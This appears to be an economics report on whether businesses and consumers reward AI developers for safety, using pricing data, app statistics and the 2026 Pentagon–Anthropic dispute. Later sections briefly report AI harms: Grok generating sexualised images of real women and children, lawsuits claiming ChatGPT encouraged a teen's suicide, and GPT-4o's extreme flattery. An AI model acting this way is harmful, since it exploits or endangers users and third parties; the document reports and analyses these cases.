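In October the average price fell another 21%, while spending on tokens grew 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If prices fell equally at both, businesses bought over a quarter more tokens for about the same money. Companies seem to keep their budgets steady and buy more tokens as prices fall, though the average price also falls when they move simple tasks to cheaper models, even if no model's price changes.

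Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that Claude is built to follow written rules about safety and honesty, and that Opus 5.5 does the same tasks for about 40% less than Opus 5. The company would have less reason to advertise the lower cost if its executives believed that customers would pay extra for safety alone.

### Customers that Anthropic would rather not have

Protecting the public can also reduce a developer's sales. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That share of its roughly $33 billion in revenue from the first nine months would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

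If Anthropic cut off all of these customers, its remaining customers would have to spend about 5% to 8% more to replace the revenue. The real loss would be smaller, because some customers would start following the rules and because Anthropic was short of computing power and could have sold some of the freed capacity to others. The violations also presumably range from trivial to serious. Still, the estimate is a rough guide to the premium needed for strict enforcement to pay for itself, and no figure in the prospectus coverage shows customers paying that much more because Anthropic enforces its rules.

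A developer with looser rules can keep such customers and might even attract the ones Anthropic turns away, so enforcement costs more if rivals don't enforce similar rules.

### Cheap models from China

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have released powerful "open-weight" models, which anybody can download and run. These are usually much cheaper to use than the best American models. If American companies avoid them over security worries, the extra money they spend on American models is a safety premium, mostly for private safety.

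Few American businesses seem to be buying Chinese models directly. Ramp's index is based on payments, which identify the company a business pays but not the model it uses, so Ramp counts payments to platforms that offer many models, including Chinese ones. In June 2026, 5.8% of the businesses that spent money on AI used such a platform, up from 4.5% in January, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). By August the share was 6.4%. First-time buyers were still choosing American developers.

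The figures could overstate or understate the use of Chinese models. These platforms also sell access to American models, so some of their customers may never use a Chinese one. But companies that download a Chinese model and run it on their own computers, or buy software that contains one, don't pay a platform.

The businesses that use these platforms don't seem to be looking for the lowest price. Their median spending on AI in June was $248 per employee, about 23 times that of the typical business that pays for AI, and 93.2% of them also paid Anthropic. They probably use a cheap model where mistakes do little damage and an expensive one where mistakes do a lot, in line with Rolfes's formula.

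Kharazian thinks American developers have advantages in trust, distribution and the products built around their models. Of the three, only trust could produce a safety premium, and these data can't separate its effect from the effects of the other two. The American models were also better, which is enough reason for many companies to pay more.

Open-weight models allow a much cleaner comparison because several companies can sell access to exactly the same model. A buyer might choose between a Chinese developer's own service and an American company that runs an identical copy on servers in Virginia. The answers would be equally good, but a different company would hold the data. If American businesses paid, say, 30% more for the copy in Virginia, that premium, adjusted for differences in speed and uptime, would directly measure what they would pay for data security. It would not measure what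 they would pay for public safety, because both copies would be equally likely to help a criminal.

### Holding capability constant

To estimate a premium across the whole market, a researcher would need to compare models that are equally capable but differ in safety. The logit model behind the choice experiments can do this with real purchases. Let s_jt be model j's share of the tokens that businesses buy in month t, and s_0t the share of some reference model. Then

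ln(s_jt / s_0t) = β × C_jt + γ × S_jt − α × p_jt + d_j + m_t + e_jt

C_jt is the model's score on a capability test, S_jt is its score on a safety test, and p_jt is its price. d_j is a constant for each developer that covers factors such as its sales force and general reputation, m_t covers changes that affect the whole market in a given month, and e_jt covers everything else. The ratio γ/α is the amount buyers will pay for one more point on the safety test.

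Suppose γ is 0.05 and α is 0.10 per dollar. One point of safety is then worth 50 cents per million tokens, so a model that scores ten points higher than an equally capable rival could charge $5 more per million tokens and keep the same market share. If the rival charges $25, that is a 20% premium. With separate scores for private safety (how well the model protects a customer's files from an intruder) and public safety (how reliably it refuses to help with a cyberattack), the researcher could also test the theory's prediction that buyers pay mainly for private safety.

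Developers tend to charge more for models that are in demand, so buyers look less sensitive to price than they are and the estimated premium is too high. To correct for this, the researcher would need price changes with an outside cause, such as cheaper chips. Anthropic's reputation also hardly changes from month to month, so the developer's constant absorbs it, and the regression can measure only the effect of differences between models from the same developer. Without the constant, though, the estimated effect of safety would include everything else that makes Anthropic popular.

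Buyers also can't reward a safety score they have never heard of. Researchers could compare a model's use in the weeks before and after an independent tester publishes a safety result for it. The model doesn't change that week, so a sudden fall in its use, with no similar fall for its rivals, would show that buyers cared about the news. This requires daily or weekly data, which services that route requests to many models routinely collect.

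Anthropic's retention rule offers another test, since banks and hospitals had more reason to object to it than software start-ups did. Ramp already tracks spending on each model by companies that use its AI spending tool. If Fable's share of spending rose by ten points among financial firms after the rule ended in September but by only four among software companies, the six-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much business Anthropic had lost because of the rule among buyers who valued their privacy more.

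## The 2026 Pentagon dispute: how consumers, companies and government reacted

In late February 2026 the US government moved to blacklist Anthropic because the company would not drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Consumers signed up for Claude in record numbers that weekend, some companies hesitated to sign contracts with Anthropic, and the Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's products. All three were reacting to the same refusal, so the dispute is a rare chance to see how a public stand on safety affects a developer's business.

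### How the dispute unfolded

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his staff to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February and gave him until Friday to accept the new wording, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a court opinion. Amodei refused on Thursday.

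On Friday President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that usually goes to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that OpenAI's models would run on the Pentagon's classified network. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that Altman said his deal contained the same core limits Anthropic had asked for. He described them as principles the Pentagon already "reflects" in law and policy. The two companies' limits looked alike on paper, and the disagreement was partly about whether a supplier could impose its own.

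### One weekend in the app stores

The most quoted figures come from Sensor Tower, a company that sells estimates of app downloads and use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives the company's daily figures for the United States.

| Change from the day before (US) | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
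| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
| Claude subscription revenue in the app | +28% | +25% | – |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT uninstalls | – | +295% | – |

After rises of 37% and 51%, Claude had about twice as many downloads on Saturday as on Thursday (1.37 × 1.51 = 2.07). On Monday it passed ChatGPT in US downloads for the first time. Google had no part in the dispute, and Gemini's downloads rose 9% over the same days, which is more than usual but far less than Claude's. A general surge of interest in chatbots therefore can't explain much of the increase in Claude's downloads.

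ChatGPT's downloads fell modestly. They had risen on Friday, and on Sunday they were about 6% below Thursday's level. Some of Saturday's fall in daily users was probably the usual weekend dip, since many people use ChatGPT for work or school. Lee puts the number of daily users only 2% below the week before.

A rise of 295% means that nearly four times as many people deleted ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday. Lee compares this with an average of 9% over the previous 30 days. The 9% is the average change in uninstalls from one day to the next, not the share of users who delete the app. If 9% of users left every day, ChatGPT would lose 94% of them in a month. Uninstalls weren't growing steadily by 9% a day either, because they would have multiplied thirteenfold in 30 days. The average daily change can be positive even without overall growth. For example, if uninstalls rise by 50% one day and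 fall by a third the next, they are back where they started, but the average change is about 8%.

Sensor Tower did not publish the most important figure, the share of ChatGPT's users who normally delete the app each day. Lee reports that the daily rate averaged three times its usual level from 28 February to 3 March. If the usual rate were 0.1% and the tripling lasted a week, 2.1% of users would delete the app instead of 0.7%, an extra loss of 1.4% of users. If the usual rate were 0.05%, the extra loss would be 0.7%.

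ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 1.4% of it had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 84%. The same users switching could therefore explain both a large gain for Claude and a barely visible loss for ChatGPT.

Deleting an app is also a weak form of punishment, because it doesn't cancel a subscription and the user can still use the website. Users give up even less by leaving a bad review, and one-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775% on the Saturday.

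### Subscriptions

Card payments are better evidence because they record what people spent. For TechCrunch, the consumer transaction firm Indagari analysed billions of anonymised payments by about 28 million Americans. It found that Claude gained paying subscribers in record numbers between January and February, and that former subscribers also came back in record numbers. Most new subscribers chose the cheapest paid plan, at $20 a month. Anthropic said its paid subscriptions had more than doubled since the start of the year.

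OpenAI was also still gaining paying subscribers quickly, and ChatGPT remained far ahead. If many subscribers cancelled in protest, even more people signed up.

The card data are limited evidence of how consumers reacted to the dispute. They arrive two weeks late and ran only to early March, so they cover the first days after OpenAI's deal but can't show whether people who subscribed in anger that weekend renewed. The number of new Claude subscribers also rose most steeply between late January and Amodei's refusal on 26 February. The press had been reporting the dispute since late January, so the dispute may have contributed to that rise, but the blacklisting and OpenAI's deal came too late to have caused it.

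EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) concludes from these data that trust in a brand can drive growth in business AI. Indagari's data can't support that conclusion because they don't cover Anthropic's business customers.

### Advertisements and new tools

Anthropic did several other things in those weeks that could have attracted customers. It ran Super Bowl ads mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. It had released Claude Cowork in January, and Claude Code was becoming very popular. Both tools required a paid subscription.

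Claude's ranking in Apple's US App Store helps to separate these causes. Claude was 124th on 28 January, according to Lee, and 42nd just before the Super Bowl advertisements, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The advertisements put it in the top ten, and it reached first place on 28 February. So most of the climb came before the blacklisting.

Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from another firm that estimates app use, attributes Claude's success in February largely to better products and paid campaigns to get people to install the app. Apptopia doubts that support for a company under government pressure was the main cause. One reason it gives is that Claude's churn, the share of users who stop using the app, fell from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February 2026, the largest improvement of any chatbot app. Admiration for the company's principles could also have lowered churn,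 but the dispute was not yet public for most of that period.

Apptopia's explanation fits the month's downloads better than the weekend's. No new product explains why Claude's downloads doubled in two days while Gemini's hardly moved. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) cites TechCrunch figures showing that Claude also became the most downloaded free iPhone app in six other countries, including Germany and Canada. An American football advertisement presumably had less effect in some of them, such as Luxembourg. Most plausibly, the dispute produced a sharp spike on top of a rise that was already under way, and advertising and new tools produced most of that rise.

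Users' later spending also points to the tools. In May 2026 Claude earned an average of $2.76 per user on American phones, up from less than $0.50 the previous September, according to Sensor Tower (2026). People who downloaded Claude in protest and kept the free version would have lowered that average. It rose because more users were paying, or were paying more, and the tools gave them a reason to.

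### Who took ChatGPT's share

In March 2026 ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users fell below half for the first time. By the end of May it was 46.4%, with Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3%, according to Sensor Tower figures reported in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026). EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* dates the start of the decline to September 2025, months before the Pentagon deal. Between August 2025 and February 2026, ChatGPT's share of daily chatbot app users worldwide fell by 16 points and Gemini's rose by 16, according to Apptopia.

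Apptopia's estimates for the United States show what changed afterwards. The later ones come from Apptopia's brief for May.

| Share of US daily users of chatbot apps | August 2025 | January 2026 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 57% | 45.3% | 42% | 38.1% |
| Gemini | about 13% | about 25% | 25% | about 25% |
| Claude | – | 1.5% | nearly 4% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT's decline did not speed up after the dispute. It lost an average of 2.5 points a month between August and February, and about 2 points a month between February and April. In those last two months, Gemini stopped gaining and Claude gained nine points. The dispute may have influenced where people went when they left ChatGPT, while doing little to make them leave. That would fit both the doubled downloads and the ordinary rate of decline, but the table can't prove it, because improvements to Claude would have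 had the same effect.

ChatGPT also kept growing while its share shrank. Its app reached a billion monthly users in May, faster than any app before it. In the third quarter of 2026 it became the world's highest-earning app for the first time, while Claude rose two places to eighth, according to Sensor Tower figures reported in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026). Another firm, Graphite, estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of sessions across six chatbots in September (*Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, EconoTimes, 2026). A share of sessions counts heavy users many times, so it can be much higher than a share of users. Neither the revenue ranking nor the session share suggests that ChatGPT's heaviest users had left.

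By late summer Meta AI had passed Gemini, 17.7% to 17.2%, to become the second-largest chatbot app in the United States, according to Apptopia's September brief. Meta can promote its assistant to everyone on Facebook and Instagram, which seems to help an app more than a week of favorable news coverage.

### Using several assistants at once

How far one developer's gain is another's loss depends on how many people use more than one assistant (multihoming), and estimates of this vary widely. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed people in late 2025, mostly through Reddit and professional networks, and found that the great majority used at least two. Fortune (2026) reported an Apptopia estimate of one in five just before the dispute, and Apptopia's July brief, which applied a stricter test, found fewer.

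| Source | Who was counted | What counted as using an assistant | Share using two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awan and colleagues | 170 engaged users, late 2025 | Any active use in six months | 82.4% |
| Zou | 1,999 American users, June 2026 | Deliberately sending different tasks to different services | 43% |
| Fortune, from Apptopia's data | App users, early 2026 | Using more than one app | about 20% |
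| Apptopia | American app users, spring 2026 | Opening an app at least five times in a month | 14% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Many people have tried a second assistant, but few regularly open two assistant apps on the same phone. Apptopia also misses people who use ChatGPT on a phone and Claude on an office computer, which is probably common because Claude is popular for coding.

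In January, 58.3% of people who used Claude's app also used ChatGPT, according to Apptopia's June brief, while only 1.4% of ChatGPT's app users also used Claude. Both shares rose over the following months, the second reaching 3.7% in May. Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's customers on phones, although the number of Americans using ChatGPT's app each day had fallen 12% since the start of the year.

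Apptopia also measured how the time people spent in one app changed after they downloaded another. In most of the pairs it examined, people spent more time in the app they already had. The exception was people who had ChatGPT and added Claude, whose time in ChatGPT fell by 13.5% over the next 30 days. If all of the 3.7% who used both apps in May had cut back this much, ChatGPT would have lost about half a percent of its phone time.

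Multihoming also distorts market shares. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's monthly user figures for May as more than 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each figure by the service's market share gives about 2.4 billion. Sensor Tower therefore seems to add up the users of every service, so someone who uses two services is counted twice. If 100 people use only ChatGPT and 30 of them start using Claude as well, ChatGPT's share falls from 100% to 77% even though it has lost no users.

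Multihoming, or using more than one assistant, makes it easy for users to reward a developer for safety, because they can try Claude without giving up ChatGPT. But because they can keep using ChatGPT, the reward is small. In June, more than three months after the dispute, Claude was still the main assistant of only 7% of the users in Zou's survey.

### What became of QuitGPT

QuitGPT, the organised boycott of ChatGPT, began in January 2026, before OpenAI had a Pentagon deal. Some supporters objected to the use of AI by Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that carries out deportations, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. Others objected to a $25 million donation that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made to a political group supporting Trump, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*.

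The campaign claimed 700,000 participants at first, 2.5 million in the week after OpenAI's deal and four million by the spring. These figures don't measure cancellations. According to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, the 2.5 million included people who had cancelled a subscription, people who had only promised to stop using ChatGPT, and people who had shared news of their boycott on social media. People who had never used ChatGPT could also join.

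Alberto worked out what a much larger boycott would cost OpenAI. If ten million people left and one in twenty of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions, or $10 million a month. That is about 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026. This assumes protesters are no more likely to pay than other users, which may understate the loss, since people who care enough to boycott an assistant probably use it a lot. If one in five had been paying, the loss would be 1.6%.

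In June the campaign's website still gave its total as four million, according to Pearl. psstpsst's *Raving Against the Machine*, a newsletter sympathetic to the campaign, credits it with persuading all four million to cancel subscriptions. According to Alberto, ChatGPT had about 35 million individual subscribers in early March. If four million of them had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost more than a tenth of its consumer subscriptions, which is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT becoming the world's highest-earning app a few months later.

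### What Anthropic told the courts about its customers

Anthropic sued, and according to its court filings, companies reacted very differently. More than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about working with it. One had paused a $15 million deal, and others were holding up deals worth $80 million until Anthropic gave them the right to cancel. In total, Anthropic said, billions of dollars of revenue were at risk.

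Anthropic made these claims as a litigant. To persuade a judge to suspend the government's order, it had to show that the order was doing it serious harm, so it had an incentive to report lost business but not customers who called to congratulate it. Lying to a court is risky, though, and the specific deals are more believable than the billions, which were a forecast. The two sums Anthropic named total $95 million, about 0.3% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year.

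Companies' doubts were probably about the government more than about Claude. A business that asks for the right to cancel fears being locked into a contract with a supplier it may have to drop. If it sells to the Pentagon, the label could force it to remove Claude from some of its work at short notice. The government did interrupt service in June, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models and developers in India lost access overnight, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). For these buyers, a developer's willingness to defy the government creates a risk of interrupted service, which is a reason to pay less or insist on better terms.

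Other businesses were buying more from Anthropic. The share of Ramp's customers that paid the company rose faster in March than in any other month. Ramp's customers include many small firms that have never sold anything to the Pentagon, while the filings concern deals worth millions, so the two accounts may both be accurate. Anthropic's growth figures also imply that its total revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the blacklisting, from less than $5 billion in the first quarter to about $11.6 billion in the second. Nobody can know how much faster it would have grown without the label. By late March a judge had temporarily blocked part of the government's action, so the full effect that Anthropic feared never had time to develop.

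### The government as a customer

The Pentagon reacted more strongly than any other buyer. On 6 March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days. By September about 90% of the classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, according to the department's chief technology officer, whom Constantin cites. The Pentagon contract was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year. The greater danger was that the government would scare off everybody who did business with Anthropic.

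Two courts then reached opposite results, because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco permanently blocked the first designation, finding it "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's criticism of the government. CDR Salamander (2026), in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, quotes a CNN report that the government had also denied the company a hearing before punishing it. Lin's ruling doesn't oblige the military to buy Claude. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains that the Pentagon may reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, but may not tell its contractors to stop doing unrelated business with that supplier.

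On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers suppliers that might secretly sabotage a product, and that its history concerns hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

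The panel delayed the effect of its ruling, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear it. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the president's side.

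Katsas's reasoning concerns the economics of safety as much as the law. A developer that can prevent its model from taking part in mass surveillance protects the public, but a general who wants the model to do whatever the law allows would see that ability as a defect, because the product might refuse an order. Public and private safety conflict more sharply here than they did over Anthropic's data retention rule, and this buyer is powerful enough to change the terms for everybody. In June a presidential memo barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves first. Developers would now have much less to offer if they tried to win military contracts by promising strict limits.

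### What consumers rewarded

Consumers rewarded Anthropic for a decision about what it would let one customer do, not for a safer product. The version of Claude they downloaded on Saturday made as many mistakes, protected their data in the same way and refused the same requests as the version available on Thursday.

That decision mostly protected people other than Claude's customers, so it counts as public safety, which buyers in theory have little reason to pay for. The response fits that theory mainly because customers gave up so little to reward Anthropic. Downloading Claude was free, and its basic subscription cost $20 a month, the same as ChatGPT's. Users who switched lost a familiar product and perhaps their chat history, though Anthropic had just made that history easier to move with an import feature. Someone who values strangers' safety only slightly may switch when it costs no extra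 money, and the dispute gives no evidence about how many would have switched for an extra $5 a month. It suggests that public safety can win a developer some market share when its price and quality match a rival's, but not that it can pay for expensive safeguards.

Consumers may also have been rewarding Anthropic's perceived politics rather than its position on safety. Trump had called it a "Radical Left AI company", which would have made many Americans either more or less inclined to use its products. QuitGPT's complaints were as much about Trump's allies and immigration enforcement as about weapons. If politics was the main motive, a developer that took an equally careful position without quarrelling with a president would not be rewarded for it. Comparing downloads in Republican and Democratic areas would help separate the two motives, since fear of autonomous weapons is presumably less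 partisan than dislike of Trump, but no such comparison seems to exist.

The two companies also differed less than people thought. Axios reported that the Pentagon had agreed to limits for OpenAI similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic had never opposed all military use, and it had already loosened its terms for national security work. Pearl calls its reputation as a folk hero "probably somewhat unearned". Buyers may have reacted less to the text of either contract than to seeing Anthropic refuse a demand and OpenAI sign within hours, a deal that Altman conceded looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

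### The safety promise Anthropic dropped that week

On 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Anthropic loosened its safety policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out the safeguards Anthropic would need before it built or released models with dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes that commitment and the version that replaced it.

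The new version drops the promise to pause and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) says it made the change because tests often can't establish whether a model has crossed a danger line, governments have moved slowly, and one company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" was a reason, according to Firstpost. The new policy is stricter in some respects, since Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have outside experts review it. But Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets, not hard commitments.

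Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI developer's safety promises were worth anything. Customers seem to have hardly reacted. There was no equivalent of QuitGPT, and nobody has linked a drop in the app or card data to the policy. Claude's downloads jumped by 37% three days after the announcement.

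Anthropic's new policy concerned catastrophic risk, which in theory customers will neglect. It was also difficult to act on. Users who disliked OpenAI's Pentagon deal had an obvious alternative, but those who disliked Anthropic's policy would have had to compare it with OpenAI's and Google's, and both companies had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. Anthropic had hoped for this race to the top, but customers played little visible part in it. They also did nothing visible to stop competition from later pushing the other way.

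The two events came so close together that the data can't rule out a small penalty. If the new policy had persuaded 1% of Claude's users to leave that week, Sensor Tower's estimates would have shown slightly slower growth, which would have been hard to notice in a week when downloads doubled.

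## What users did after other AI safety incidents

Consumers who downloaded Claude during the Pentagon dispute were reacting to a refusal. Customers have a more direct reason to leave when an AI product hurts somebody, but three incidents suggest that few do. In one of the incidents, the harmful feature probably attracted customers.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photos of real women and children so that they appeared nearly naked. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimate that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

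*Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) gives Apptopia's estimates of what users did next. Social Media Today reports figures from AppMagic, another firm that tracks apps, and Aaj TV's *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) reports figures from Similarweb, which tracks both apps and web traffic. SpaceX, the rocket company that bought Grok's developer xAI in February 2026, published its own counts in its stock-market prospectus (*S-1/A*). It had an interest in showing growth because it was about to sell shares.

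| Measure of Grok's use | Late 2025 | January to March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads a day (Apptopia) | about 500,000 | nearly 1 million (early January) | – |
| Share of US daily users of chatbot apps (Apptopia) | 12.0% | 15.2% (January) | – |
| Downloads a month (AppMagic) | – | over 20 million (January) | 8.3 million |
| Monthly users of Grok's AI features (SpaceX) | 89 million | 117 million (end of March) | – |
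| Paid Grok subscriptions (SpaceX) | 0.9 million | 1.9 million (end of March) | – |
| Daily users on phones (Similarweb) | – | 13.9 million (March) | 12.2 million |

Grok grew fastest while the publicity was at its worst. It climbed from 44th place in Apple's App Store on the day after Christmas to 4th, according to Sherwood News. Its share of US daily users rose by just under one percentage point a month during 2025, then by 3.2 points in January 2026. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) gives a higher January share, 17.8%, also from Apptopia, but its shares for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out all smaller apps.

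Some of the new users presumably wanted to make such images, and others were probably curious about an app in the news. Nate Elliott, an analyst at EMARKETER, told Reuters he suspected that promotion on X was the biggest reason for Grok's growth. That could explain much of the growth during 2025, but X was already promoting Grok before downloads doubled. Grok was also becoming less dependent on X. The share of its users who also used X fell from 63% to 46% over three quarters, according to Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X*.

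An app's user count can grow even as some people leave in disgust, but churn estimates show no sign of this at Grok. Apptopia estimates that about 36% of Grok's American users stopped using the app in the first quarter of 2026, down from 45% in the second quarter of 2025.

The doubling of paid subscriptions is harder to interpret. The March count includes a cheaper plan, SuperGrok Lite, that the December count doesn't. X also responded to the outcry by limiting Grok's image tool on X to paying users, which may have led some people to subscribe. Most of them would have bought X's own paid plans, though, which grew only from 4.1 million to 4.4 million subscribers.

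Grok's popularity fell in the spring. AppMagic estimated about 277,000 downloads a day in April, well below Apptopia's estimate for the weeks before the scandal, though the two firms may count differently. Similarweb ranked Grok second among chatbot apps in January and fifth in April. If people had been leaving because the images appalled them, the decline should have begun in January. Social Media Today links it to the limits on free users. If that is right, a measure against misuse drove away more users than the misuse did. But the decline may have had other causes, since ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were also improving, and Musk admitted in March that xAI needed rebuilding.

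Theory predicts this weak reaction when the victims are not the customers. A safeguard would have made the product worse for the people who typed the requests.

### Character.AI and ChatGPT after the lawsuits

In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. After more lawsuits, the company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then (Fortune, 2025).

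A year after the first suit, Character.AI still had roughly 20 million monthly users, around 10% of them under 18, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A single total can't show whether the lawsuits slowed its growth. The ban could directly drive away about two million users at most, if every known minor left.

The loss in time spent could be larger or smaller than a tenth, depending on how long teenagers chatted compared with adults. Some teenagers will have stayed for the stories and videos the company still offered them, and others will have passed as adults. Character.AI's website had about 184 million visits a month around the time of the ban, according to Jones in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. A fall in those visits in December 2025, with no similar fall at other companion services, would be a fair measure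 of how much traffic the company lost because of the ban. A rise at the other services would suggest that the teenagers had moved there and that the ban protected fewer of them than it seemed to.

Character.AI's ban upset the teenagers it was meant to protect, so they were not asking for it. Their parents had more reason to want it, but parents can't cancel a free account they don't know about. The pressure on the company came mostly from courts and regulators.

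In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, several of them also over suicides.

ChatGPT kept growing after the first suit. OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly users at the start of August and 800 million in October. But ChatGPT missed OpenAI's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and OpenAI then missed several monthly sales targets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The article links the missed sales to Anthropic's gains in coding and business software.

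The lawsuits could have driven some users away from ChatGPT, which began losing share to Gemini in September 2025, a few weeks after the first suit. But Google had just released a very popular image tool, which could also explain the shift. Grok was gaining users too, and people worried about a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable teenager would be unlikely to choose it.

Most of ChatGPT's users may also have seen no risk to themselves. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations that showed signs of suicidal planning. Even if all of them had left, the loss would have been small compared with the increase of 100 million users. Everyone else would have had to leave out of concern for other people, whether strangers or someone at home.

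### When users object to caution

Users have protested much more visibly when a developer took something away. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, an older model that many had grown attached to. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts that carried the #Keep4o hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and sorted the complaints into ten themes. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts did both, and 59% fitted none of the themes.

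To test why private disappointment became a public campaign, Lai searched the posts for words about losing a choice and words about users' rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", 52% did. Posts expressed grief about equally often whether or not they mentioned choice. Lai concludes that people objected to the way OpenAI made the change as well as to the loss itself, though the study can show only that the two kinds of language went together.

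The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they represent committed protesters rather than ChatGPT's users in general. Few of them wrote about moving to another service. Lai explains this with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (staying and complaining). People who believed their companion existed only inside ChatGPT could not take it to another service. Market shares reflect only exit, so they would not show a protest that changed OpenAI's policy within a week.

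OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a better model, and Lai doesn't treat the withdrawal of GPT-4o as a safety measure, so it would be a stretch to call #Keep4o a protest against safety. But the warmth that users missed was partly the trait that worried specialists. After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o's flattery became so extreme that OpenAI reversed the update.

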